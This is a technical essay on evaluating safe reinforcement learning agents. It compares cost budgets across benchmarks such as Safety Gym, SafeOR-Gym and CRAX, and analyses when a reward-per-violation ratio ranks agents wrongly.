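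B2R kept its normalised cost below the budget of 1 on 35 of the 38 tasks. On the tasks from the Safety Gym family, its average return was 0.42 and its average normalised cost was 0.73. The Constrained Decision Transformer, an older method, had a higher return of 0.54 but went slightly over budget, with a normalised cost of 1.06. Readers might well prefer the older method if they treat the budget as a rough guide rather than a strict limit.

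Su and colleagues average each task's score over three budgets, which can hide a failure. An agent with normalised costs of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.7 averages 0.9 and counts as safe, although it exceeded one of its budgets by 70%.

### Weighted scores in SafeOR-Gym

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests industrial planning rather than robots. The tasks in its nine environments include scheduling a chemical plant, deciding when to turn power generators on, blending raw materials, and managing stock in a supply chain. Costs are penalties for breaking operating rules, such as overfilling storage or starting a task without the required equipment.

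Most of these problems involve no randomness, so an optimisation program can calculate the best possible return that respects every constraint. This is an advantage over Safety Gym, where nobody knows how much return a perfectly safe agent could earn. Ramanujam and colleagues count an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm's return is within 35% of the calculated optimum and its cost is below 25.

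Their ranking has no cliff at the budget. They first discard any algorithm that another one beats on both return and cost. They then score the others with

S = α × (scaled return) − (1 − α) × (scaled cost),

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 within each environment and α is the weight on return. They calculate S for 101 values of α between 0 and 1. The algorithm that comes first for the largest share of those values is the best performer.

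This avoids choosing one price for violations, but the scaling effectively chooses a range of prices. Suppose that the scales run from the lowest to the highest value among all algorithms tested, and that three algorithms have these results:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Scaled return | Scaled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

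Y beats X whenever α is above 1/3, so Y is the best performer even though its cost is four times the budget. If Z's cost were 200 instead of 1,000, Y's scaled cost would be 0.5, and Y would beat X only when α is above 0.71. X would then be the best performer. The ranking of X and Y therefore depends on Z's cost, which should be irrelevant to it. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour algorithms with high returns.

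TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. Of the eight settings in the main comparison, it was the best performer in three and met the budget in five, and in seven no other algorithm beat it on both return and cost. But two of its three wins came on the chemical scheduling problems, where no algorithm got reasonably close to the optimum. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that these problems are hard because a small change in an action can abruptly make a plan infeasible, which makes them poorly suited to gradual learning.

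### CRAX and the current leaders

The newest of these benchmarks is CRAX (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). It runs the simulation and the training on a graphics processor, and reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks that both contain. CRAX has eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Some resemble the older navigation tasks, while others require a humanoid to walk under a low ceiling or a six-legged spider to keep certain feet off the floor.

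Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, used ten seeds, and measured the final policy over 128 episodes. They counted an agent as safe if its average cost was below 25. In each of the 24 environments (eight tasks at three levels), they ranked the safe agent with the highest return first.

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Wins | Environments within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
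| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Bounds the expected cost of each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves return when within budget and reduces cost otherwise | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price for cost | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price with a controller that damps oscillation | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
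| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |

P3O and FOCOPS achieve the highest returns within the budget, while PPO-Lagrangian stays within it most reliably. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. FOCOPS does better here than on the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lagrangian's reliability is the most consistent finding across the three robot benchmarks.

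Some of the wins mean little. On the hardest spider task, P3O won with a return of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6 at a cost more than five times the budget. In practice, no algorithm solved that task. PPO's two wins came in environments where its costs, 20.2 and 21.8, were within the budget even though it ignores the constraint.

Other wins depended on tiny differences in cost. On the easiest task in which Point drives to goals, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. On the hardest task for a robot arm, CRPO earned 140.0 at a cost that rounds to 25.0 and lost to FOCOPS, which earned 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. Methods that aim for the budget will end up close to it, so measurement noise can easily decide whether they exceed it. Publishing the margin, with its uncertainty, beside the count of wins would be more informative.

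Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the algorithms from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four, not even unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful. On the other three, returns fell and the budget became harder to meet. Nearly all the scores above come from agents that receive clean measurements of their surroundings, which a robot in a warehouse would not have.

### Does a budget of 25 deserve the word "safe"?

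A cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows violations in 2.5% of steps. A warehouse robot that reached that limit would spend 90 seconds of every hour on the walkways. It would not be safe by the strictest definition in Gu and colleagues' review, which requires that an agent never reach an unsafe state.

Agents trained with a budget of 25 mostly end up close to it rather than far below it. Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings of three constrained algorithms on two navigation tasks, and the final cost was within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration. Under the training objective, an agent below its budget gains nothing by violating less, so a budget of 25 in these tasks leads to about 25 violations.

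The first argument for tolerances is that perfect safety may be impossible. Tomilin and colleagues compare a self-driving car, which has imperfect sensors and cannot predict every pedestrian, with a nuclear reactor, whose controller has no margin for error. If the car cannot be perfectly safe, a requirement of zero violations would reject every controller, including the best one. The hardest spider task shows the same problem. Five constrained algorithms earned almost no reward there, yet each still had a cost between 1.1 and 1.6. With a cost limit of zero, all five would fail, and Safety Gym's ranking rule could not determine which was best.

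A budget of zero also breaks the standard training method, which penalizes cost using a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier falls only when measured cost is under the budget, and cost can't be less than zero. Wherever some violations are unavoidable, the multiplier keeps rising until the agent in effect ignores its reward.

Even moderately tightening the safety budget can substantially reduce return. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, moving from 25 to 15 lost much more return than moving from 25 to 35 gained. This makes sense if an agent first gives up the violations that add the least return.

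However, these arguments don't justify a budget of 25 on every task. On the humanoid speed-limit task in Safety-Gymnasium, a Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier had a normalised cost of 0.00, equivalent to fewer than about 0.13 violations per episode. It also had the highest return of the eight constrained algorithms, 73% of PPO's. FOCOPS had a normalised cost of 0.93 and a slightly lower return, yet both agents count as within a budget of 25.

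In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) argue that budgets suit quantities such as fuel or total exposure, where the sum matters, but that a budget of any size is wrong for many other limits. If a walking robot overloads a joint, staying within the limit for the next 40 steps does not undo the overload.

Their alternative gives each step a continuation probability that falls with the size of the violation c, for example exp(−λc). This probability multiplies the agent's current reward and all its later rewards. With λ = 0.2, the value in their walking experiments, a violation of size 1 cuts current and later rewards by about 18%. The method has no allowance for violations, so every violation reduces the agent's rewards.

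However, Milosevic and colleagues say their method discourages unsafe actions without prohibiting them, so it does not guarantee zero violations. They describe hard safety in every state as a stronger guarantee that needs other tools, such as a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. Their method also does not reliably meet a conventional cost budget. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the Car robot presses buttons, one version either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its return.

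It seems reasonable for the target to depend on the harm. A tolerance makes sense for brushing against a vase or briefly exceeding a speed limit that has a large margin built in. For hitting a person, the target should be zero, and researchers should report how often an agent misses it, even if every agent does. "Within budget" would describe the benchmark results more accurately than "safe", because "safe" suggests that someone has judged 25 violations to be harmless, and Ray and colleagues never did.

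### Budgets, seeds and tuning

Using the same cost budget of 25 makes results from different benchmarks look more comparable than they are. In CRAX, episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps depending on the task, so this budget allows an average cost per step of 0.125 in the shortest episodes and 0.0125 in the longest. Some CRAX costs also grow with the severity of the violation. SafeOR-Gym applies the threshold to total industrial penalties over episodes that typically last about 30 steps or fewer, so there it does not correspond to violations in 2.5% of steps.

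Tasks with the same name can also differ between benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues made most of the tasks they inherited harder, and they warn against comparing scores on those tasks with published Safety-Gymnasium results. They closely matched one task, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, and both benchmarks gave a return near 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25.

Whether an algorithm counts as safe on a task can also depend on the code. Ji and colleagues ran their own version of PPO-Lagrangian and the version OpenAI released with Safety Gym on the same task, driving the Point robot to goals. Their version exceeded the budget, at 1.5 times the limit, and earned 47% of PPO's return. OpenAI's stayed within the budget, at 0.77 times the limit, and earned 66%.

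Chance also affects how the algorithms rank. Tomilin and colleagues ran every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean score. It was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the number that Ray and colleagues used, the intervals overlapped so much that the order of the algorithms was unclear. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three seeds is weak evidence that a result is stable.

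An agent's average cost over seeds can also be within the safety limit when some individual runs exceed it. Milosevic and colleagues describe one of their agents as feasible after longer training on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, with a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. With that much spread, some of the runs very probably exceeded the limit of 25.

Tuning may matter most. PPO has a setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how much each update can change the policy. Tomilin and colleagues set it to 0.3 in their main comparison. On the easiest task in which Point pushes a block, FOCOPS had the highest return, 64.3, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6. In a separate test with three seeds and shorter training, lowering the setting to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25 to 81 with almost no change in cost. PPO-PID and P3O improved by similar amounts. FOCOPS does not use this setting, and its best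 return in any of their tuning tests on that task was 71, so changing this one setting was enough to reverse the ranking.

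## What does reward per violation measure?

When one agent has the higher return and another has the lower cost, a benchmark that reports the two separately needs an extra rule to rank them. Some researchers instead use *reward per violation*, which is the average reward divided by the violation rate over the same period. In the warehouse example, policy A averages a reward of 10 and 0.01 violations per episode, so its ratio is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. B's is 500 and C's is 90.

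### From two averages to the gap between violations

Suppose a robot runs for T steps without changing its policy, collects a total reward G and commits N violations. Then

reward per violation = (G / T) / (N / T) = G / N.

Reward per violation is the mean reward the robot earns between one violation and the next. The length of the run cancels out of the ratio, leaving G / N, the total reward divided by the number of violations. Cutting the run at every violation gives N stretches that each end in a violation, plus an unfinished one. In a long run with many violations, the unfinished stretch holds a negligible share of the reward, so G / N is the average reward per stretch.

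Reward per violation is also the average reward per step multiplied by the average number of steps between violations. A earns 0.01 per step and goes 100,000 steps between violations, which gives 1,000. C earns nine times as much per step but goes only 1,000 steps between violations, which gives 90.

Reward per violation is an average over the gaps between violations, which differs from the reward a robot will earn between now and its next violation. If C committed a violation exactly every 1,000 steps, then from a random time the next violation would be 500 steps away on average, and the robot would earn about 45 before it.

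The derivation assumes that, as the run gets longer, both averages settle at values that don't depend on where the robot started or on early luck. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) defines the two usual conditions, either of which is enough. A decision process is *irreducible* if, under every deterministic policy, all the states form a single group that the agent keeps revisiting. It is *unichain* if there may also be some states that the agent eventually leaves for good.

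Without such a condition, the ratio of the averages may not match the long-run ratio of any robot. Suppose a robot ends up stuck on one of two floors with equal probability. On the busy floor it earns 90 per episode with one violation, and on the quiet floor it earns 10 with 0.01 violations. Dividing the average reward by the average number of violations gives 50 / 0.505, or about 99, but each robot's long-run ratio is either 90 or 1,000.

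The way a tester calculates the ratio also matters:

- The denominator should count separate entries into prohibited states. If it counts prohibited steps, the result is reward per unsafe step.
- The tester should divide one average by the other, not average the ratios of individual episodes. Policy A has no violations in about 99% of its episodes, so those episodes have no ratio.
- Neither average should be discounted. A discounted reward divided by a discounted cost gives early steps more weight, so it no longer equals the mean reward between violations.

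### What maximising the ratio selects

A policy change that raises both return and violations improves the ratio only if return grows by a larger factor than violations. B's return is five times A's, but B commits ten times as many violations, so its ratio is half of A's.

Reward per violation is the right comparison when the amount of work is fixed and time is unlimited. If the warehouse needs deliveries worth a reward of 9,000, A would take 900 episodes and commit 9 violations on average, B would take 180 episodes and commit 18, and C would take 100 episodes and commit 100. The expected number of violations is the amount of work divided by the ratio, so the policy with the highest ratio finishes the work with the fewest expected violations. The ratio doesn't reflect how long the work takes. If only 100 episodes are available, A leaves eight ninths of the work undone.

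### Ratio-maximising decision processes

The idea is much older than modern reinforcement learning. Zadorojniy and colleagues trace it to Cyrus Derman, whose *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) showed that linear programming can find the best rules for several control problems. Linear programming maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums.

Kallenberg sets out the program for average reward. Each variable is the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in a given state and takes a given action. The shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The average reward is the sum of the shares, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action.

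The violation rate is a weighted sum of the same shares, so reward per violation is one weighted sum divided by another. The standard way to remove the division is to scale the variables so that the violation rate equals 1, instead of requiring them to add up to 1, and then maximise the reward. Each variable now gives the average number of times the agent takes a given action in a given state between two violations, so the maximum is the most reward available per violation.

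*Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) calls the ratio of average reward to average cost the *efficiency* of a policy. It requires every action to have a positive cost, which suits fuel or time. If every step has a cost of 1, efficiency is the average reward per step. Violations don't meet this requirement, because most steps have a cost of zero. Zadorojniy and colleagues use a weaker requirement that allows violations, which is that every policy must have a positive average reward and a positive average risk.

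Linear programming requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Suttle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that there had been very little work on learning algorithms for ratios, and introduces two. One is based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Suttle and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy when the estimates fit in a table. The other is an actor-critic method, in which one component adjusts the policy and another evaluates it. They prove that it converges when the evaluation is a linear function of chosen features. Neither proof covers the deep neural networks that most current agents use.

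Zadorojniy and colleagues (2023) generalised the objective by raising the risk to a power:

maximise E(R) / E(C)^ω, with ω (omega) between 0 and 1.

At ω = 0 the risk drops out and only return counts. At ω = 1 the score is reward per violation. These are the scores in the warehouse:

| Policy | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 50 | 158 | 500 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 |

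C ranks first when the power ω is 0, B when it is 0.5 and A when it is 1. The power determines how much extra return justifies extra violations. If violations rise tenfold, the score improves only if return rises by a factor of more than 10^ω, which is about 3.2 when ω is 0.5. Violations rise tenfold from A to B and again from B to C. At ω = 0.5, B beats A because its return is 5 times as high, and it beats C because C's return is only 1.8 times B's. C ranks first when ω is below about 0.26, and A ranks first when it is above about 0.70.

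Their algorithm starts from the policy with the lowest risk. It compares every riskier policy that differs from the current one in a single state, and moves to the one that gains the most reward per unit of added risk. It repeats this until no such change adds risk, then returns the policy with the best score it visited. If A, B and C differ from one another in a single state, the move from A to B gains 40 reward for 0.09 extra violations, or 444 per violation. The move from B to C gains another 40 for 0.9 extra violations, or 44 per violation. These ratios equal the penalties at which the policies tied in the first section.

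Zadorojniy and colleagues also prove that mixing policies never helps under this objective. For any two neighbouring policies on the algorithm's path, one of the two always scores at least as high as any mixture of them. The mixture of B and C was best under a budget of 0.2 violations, but its reward per violation is 272, well below B's 500.

Their experiment provides little evidence about reward per violation, however, because they gave both reward and risk negative values and minimised the ratio. They used 150 random five-by-five grids to test a version of the algorithm that learns from recorded data. The learned policies had ratios about 2.64 times the theoretical optimum on average, where lower is better, and adding more noise to the data barely changed this figure.

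### The price hidden in the ratio

Maximising the ratio implies a particular penalty for each violation, even though nobody has to choose one. The relevant theorem is stated in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976), which credits it to Jagannathan and Dinkelbach. Applied to policies, it means that the best achievable ratio equals the penalty at which the best penalised score is zero, provided every policy has a positive cost.

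To prove this, let ρ (rho) be the best ratio. No policy has a higher ratio, so E(R) − ρ × E(C) is zero or less for every policy, and it equals zero only for a policy whose ratio is ρ. In the warehouse, ρ is A's ratio of 1,000. At a penalty of 1,000 per violation, A scores 0, B scores −50 and C scores −910.

Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967) gives an algorithm based on this theorem. It solves a series of penalty problems, each time using the winner's ratio as the next penalty:

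1. With a penalty of 0, C wins with a score of 90. Its ratio is 90.
2. With a penalty of 90, A scores 9.1, B scores 41 and C scores 0. B wins, and its ratio is 500.
3. With a penalty of 500, A scores 5, B scores 0 and C scores −410. A wins, and its ratio is 1,000.
4. With a penalty of 1,000, A wins with a score of 0, so 1,000 is the best ratio and the search ends.

A Lagrangian method also adjusts a penalty, but it does so to meet a budget that somebody chose. Here the penalty rises to whatever the best policy earns per violation. Ranking the warehouse policies by this ratio therefore amounts to penalizing each walkway intrusion by 1,000, more than twice the 444 at which A overtakes B, even if nobody has judged an intrusion to be that bad.

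The powers below 1 imply lower penalties. At the best policy, a 1% increase in violations is worth ω% of the return. With ω = 0.5, the best policy is B, for which 1% of the violations is 0.001 per episode and 0.5% of the return is 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.001 gives a penalty of 250 per violation, which is half of B's ratio. At that penalty, A scores 7.5, B scores 25 and C scores −160, so B ranks first. Converting ω to a penalty makes it easier to choose, because it's hard to say whether 0.5 is a sensible power, but a warehouse manager might have a view on whether 250 is a reasonable penalty for an intrusion.

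### Why experimenters use it

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) gives the most direct argument for the ratio. If one algorithm earns more reward than another at a lower cost, it is the better one. Often neither algorithm does both, so the paper compares their reward-to-cost ratios.

The result is a single number that is easy to interpret, like miles driven per crash. It also avoids two problems with the benchmark scores in the previous section. The ratio doesn't change abruptly when an agent goes over a budget, so an agent with a cost of 25.1 scores almost the same as one with a cost of 24.9. And unlike SafeOR-Gym's weighted score, each agent's ratio depends only on that agent.

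But Ramanujam and colleagues, who designed that score, warn that combining return and violations into a single number can hide meaningful trade-offs. This applies to any ratio. The experiments that follow are easier to interpret because the researchers also published return and violations separately.

### Successes per violation in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues used a ratio as their main measure for Recovery RL, the method whose safety critic estimates the chance of a future violation. A task policy proposes actions to reach the goal. When the critic's estimate for an action is too high, a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk takes over.

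They replaced reward with completed tasks, because their episodes end as soon as the agent either succeeds or violates a constraint. Their score, which they updated after every training episode, was

(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1).

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. It makes almost no difference when both counts are large, but it matters a lot when violations are rare. An agent with 99 successes scores 100 if it has had no violations and 50 if it has had one. This is why the researchers' graphs have a sawtooth shape, with a sudden drop at each violation.

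Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. In three, a point moved around obstacles or through a maze. In the fourth, the agent saw a maze only as images. In the other two, a robot arm had to pull out a red block without toppling others, and in one of these it also had to avoid a moving obstacle. They compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods and an agent that ignored constraints, using 10 seeds for each. They also tested it on a physical surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. There they compared it with the unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian method, using three seeds for each method.

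The Recovery RL paper reports that its method traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the physical robot. Most of the improvement seems to come from fewer violations, since the earlier methods often completed about as many tasks but had many more violations. The separate counts of violations and successes support this. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every simulated task, and its success rate matched or beat the next best method's on all but the arm task with the moving obstacle.

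The researchers tuned every method to maximise the ratio, which is fairer than tuning only their own but means the experiment compares each method's best ratio. A Lagrangian method tuned to complete as many tasks as possible within a fixed number of violations might have had quite different settings. The score also counts only violations during the main training run. It leaves out the recorded violations, deliberately produced by people, that Recovery RL and most of the methods it was compared with learned from first. The researchers also ran each method only three times on the physical robot, which is very few, though a threefold difference is large.

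### Reward per unsafe step in TU-Recovery

Wang, Yuan and Ren developed a related method called TU-Recovery. Its critic and recovery policy learn from random exploration before the agent has a task, with cost as the only signal. The researchers noticed that the task policy and the recovery policy could then work against each other. When a robot's goal lies behind an obstacle, the task policy moves it towards the goal, the recovery policy moves it back, and the robot goes back and forth at the edge of the risky area. To reduce this, they gave the task policy an extra reward for choosing actions similar to the recovery policy's when risk is high. They tried two versions of this reward, SL and GC, which increase with risk along differently shaped curves.

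After training, they switched off the recovery policy and tested the task policies alone on a navigation task based on Safety Gym. The results are averages over 10 seeds, with reward and cost measured per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Reward-to-cost ratio | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU-Recovery, SL version | 5.142 | 4.32 | 22.21 |
| TU-Recovery, GC version | 3.895 | 5.8 | 22.59 |
| Plain TU-Recovery | 2.960 | 8.0 | 23.68 |
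| Unconstrained agent | 1.397 | 15.84 | 22.14 |

All three versions of TU-Recovery dominate the unconstrained agent, so the ratio matters only for choosing among them. Compared with plain TU-Recovery, the SL version earns 6% less reward and incurs 46% less cost. It would also be the better choice under any penalty above about 0.40 per unit of cost, far below the 5.142 that the ratio implies. The choice of SL is therefore fairly robust, and the penalty calculation shows this more clearly than the ratio does.

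The cost here counts unsafe steps, so 5.142 would underestimate the reward between separate contacts if contacts usually last several steps.

Wang, Yuan and Ren also calculated two ratios for the training period, averaged over five runs. The first divides average reward by average cost. SL and GC are nearly tied at 2.675 and 2.669, followed by plain TU-Recovery at 2.564 and the unconstrained agent at 1.321. The second divides maximum reward by maximum cost. GC comes first at 1.421, and SL, at 1.054, falls below plain TU-Recovery, at 1.232. The ratio of averages is the better measure, because the maximum reward and maximum cost can occur at quite different times, so their ratio need not describe any period of actual behaviour.

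### Recent alternatives

Plain reward per violation seems to be uncommon in papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest recent measure is in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), which reports the percentage drop in cost for each 1% drop in reward. This measures the change from one agent to another instead of scoring each agent alone. Reward per violation improves exactly when this value is above 1, because cost has then fallen by a larger percentage than reward.

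Reward per violation can rank agents differently from the ratio of the percentage cut in violations to the percentage cut in return. Compared with warehouse policy C, policy B cuts violations by 90% and return by 44%, a ratio of about 2.0. Policy A cuts violations by 99% and return by 89%, a ratio of about 1.1. B therefore has the better ratio, although A has twice B's reward per violation.

The same paper includes a case where the agent with fewer violations has the lower reward per violation. In one test on a simulated robot, the paper's own method, SafeQIL, earned a reward of 5.27 at a cost of 34.22, while one version of a rival method, ICRL, earned 23.21 at a cost of 62.60. SafeQIL's cost was 45% lower, but its reward was 77% lower, so its reward per violation was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for ICRL. Maximising the ratio therefore doesn't always favour caution, as it does in the warehouse.

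Other recent work counts episodes that are both successful and safe. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions using camera images, uses the share of such episodes as its main score. It also reports the violation rate, but warns that a robot can achieve a low rate by rarely acting or by failing before reaching the dangerous part of the task. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes that reach the goal and, separately, those that do so without breaking a constraint. One reason it gives is that these counts remain comparable when the environment changes, whereas the reward can change just because the safe route has become longer.

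These joint counts show how often successes and violations occur in the same episode, which a ratio of totals does not. Suppose two robots each succeed in 80% of episodes and violate a constraint in 20%, so both have four successes per violating episode. If the first robot violates the constraint only in failed episodes and the second only in successful ones, then 80% of the first robot's episodes are both successful and safe, compared with 60% of the second's.

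## When does reward per violation rank the wrong agent first?

Reward per violation works well for a job of fixed size with no deadline. In other settings, it can rank first an agent that most people would reject if they saw its return and violation rate side by side. Some causes of this problem have simple fixes, while others are reasons to use a different measure.

### Agents that exceed the budget

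Multiplying an agent's reward and violations by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. A warehouse robot that earned 10,000 and entered a walkway ten times per episode would tie with policy A, which earns 10 per episode and enters a walkway once in 100 episodes. Only A would meet a budget of 0.2 violations per episode.

Safety Gym provides an example with real algorithms. Ray and colleagues published each algorithm's return and training cost rate (total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps), both relative to PPO, which ignores cost. They did not publish a reward-to-violation ratio, but dividing return by training cost rate gives a rough one, on which PPO scores 1. Level 2 has many unsafe elements, and level 1 has fewer.

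| Algorithm | Return, level 2 | Training cost rate, level 2 | Excess cost, level 2 | Ratio, level 2 | Ratio, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.621 | 0.566 | 0.428 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| TRPO | 1.061 | 1.013 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.153 | 0.195 | 0.013 | 0.78 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.126 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.66 | 1.18 |

On level 2, CPO ranks first even though it clearly exceeded the budget, and the two Lagrangian methods, which roughly met it, rank last. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 80% lower than PPO's, but its return was 85% lower, so its ratio is below 1. On level 1, TRPO-Lagrangian lost less return and ranks first with a ratio of 1.51. On the tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO itself ranks first, ahead of TRPO at 0.67 and CPO at 0.63.

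These recalculated ratios mix two periods. The return comes from the end of training, but the cost rate covers all of training, including violations by early policies that the algorithm later replaced. A ratio based on final costs would probably favour the Lagrangian methods more. For example, in an environment where PPO ends with a cost of 200 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 25, the level 2 averages would still give both CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian a ratio of about 1.2, even though TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget and CPO's cost was four times the budget.

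Discarding agents that exceed the violation budget before calculating the ratio only partly fixes the problem. In the warehouse example, policies A and B both meet a budget of 0.2 violations, but the ratio still ranks A, which earns 10, above B, which earns 50. If the warehouse already accepts 0.2 violations, it makes more sense to choose the policy with the higher return.

### Where the reward scale has its zero

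Suppose the warehouse charges every policy 6 per episode for electricity. A's ratio falls from 1,000 to 4 / 0.01 = 400, and B's falls from 500 to 44 / 0.1 = 440. B now ranks first, even though neither robot behaves differently and B still earns 40 more than A per episode. Any charge between about 5.6 and 10 has this effect. A bonus of 40 per episode instead widens A's lead, raising its ratio to 5,000 and B's to 900. With very large bonuses, the ranking depends almost entirely on violation rates.

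If the electricity is a real expense, the new ranking is reasonable. To make a net profit of 4,400, B needs 100 episodes and commits 10 violations on average, while A needs 1,100 episodes and commits 11. But reward functions often contain constants that don't represent real expenses. For example, a designer might subtract 0.006 from the reward at every step to encourage speed. In episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, this doesn't change how policies rank by return, but it reverses the order of A and B by reward per violation.

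Budgets and fixed penalties avoid this problem because subtracting the same amount from every agent's reward doesn't change the differences between agents. Someone who wants to keep the ratio can use a numerator with a natural zero, such as completed deliveries. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this by counting successes instead of reward.

### Negative rewards

If an agent's average reward is negative, extra violations raise its reward per violation. An agent with a reward of −10 and one violation scores −10, so it ranks below an agent with the same reward and ten violations, which scores −1.

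Results in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* show how misleading this can be. The agent walks through one or more rooms to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in certain areas. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, so an agent that wanders for the full 1,000 steps scores −10. These are the averages for two algorithms at the end of training in the one-room version:

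| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Reward divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-PID | −1.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| PCPO | −5.7 | 319.8 | −0.02 |

TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a controller that damps oscillation, is better than PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimisation) on both measures. PCPO still has the higher ratio, even though its cost is more than 200 times that of TRPO-PID.

Even the sign of TRPO-PID's ratio depends on how one averages the ten runs. The paper's preferred average, the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the runs), gives TRPO-PID a reward of +0.7. The published figures are consistent with eight successful runs and two that never reached the goal.

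In some tasks the reward can never be positive. Five of the nine environments that Ramanujam and colleagues built for SafeOR-Gym define reward as the negative of a cost, such as the fuel and start-up costs of power generators. Adding a constant would make the rewards positive, but the ranking would then depend on the constant chosen. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation works without this adjustment.

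### Agents that hardly do anything

A robot that earns 0.1 per episode and enters a walkway once in 100,000 episodes has a reward per violation of 10,000, ten times A's. It would take 100 times as long as A to do the same work. Requiring a minimum return would exclude this robot, but someone has to choose the minimum.

A low violation rate on its own is even weaker evidence of a useful agent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests language models on office tasks, some of which prohibit particular actions. The model that complied with those prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of the relevant tasks, ranked 14th of 16 overall. A model can therefore have the best compliance rate and still do less useful work than most others, though this result doesn't show that caution caused the low rank.

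A benchmark can detect idle agents by including tasks in which acting is safe. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which tests language-model agents that exchange messages, pairs each risky task with a harmless version that differs in a single fact, such as whether someone has given approval. An agent that never acts commits no violations in the risky version but fails the harmless one.

### Too few violations to divide by

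Policy A commits one violation in 100 episodes on average. Suppose a tester runs exactly 100 episodes, violations are independent, and the total reward is always 1,000. About 37% of such tests contain no violation, so the ratio is undefined. Adding 1 to both totals, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did, makes the score finite but very unstable:

| Violations by A | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1,001 |
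| 1 | 37% | 500.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 334 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 250 or less |

B typically has ten violations and a score of 5,001 / 11, or about 455. A scores below that in about 26% of tests, even though its true ratio is twice B's. B's count also varies between tests, and when we account for this, B scores higher than A about 37% of the time.

The added 1 also makes scores depend on test length. An agent with no violations scores its total reward plus 1, so A would score 1,001 after 100 violation-free episodes and 10,001 after 1,000. Leaving out the violation-free tests would be worse because it would remove the evidence most favourable to A. The remaining tests average 1.58 violations, so dividing their total reward by their total violations would give about 630 instead of 1,000.

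A better remedy is to invert the ratio and report violations per unit of reward. A commits 1 violation per 1,000 units of reward, B commits 2 and C about 11. The ranking is the same as long as rewards are positive, but a run that happens to have no violations scores 0 instead of infinity. The inverted ratio is still just as uncertain when violations are few.

### Averaging ratios across runs

Researchers usually train each agent several times. They can divide the total reward from all the runs by the total number of violations, or they can calculate a ratio for each run and average the ratios, and this choice can change which agent ranks first.

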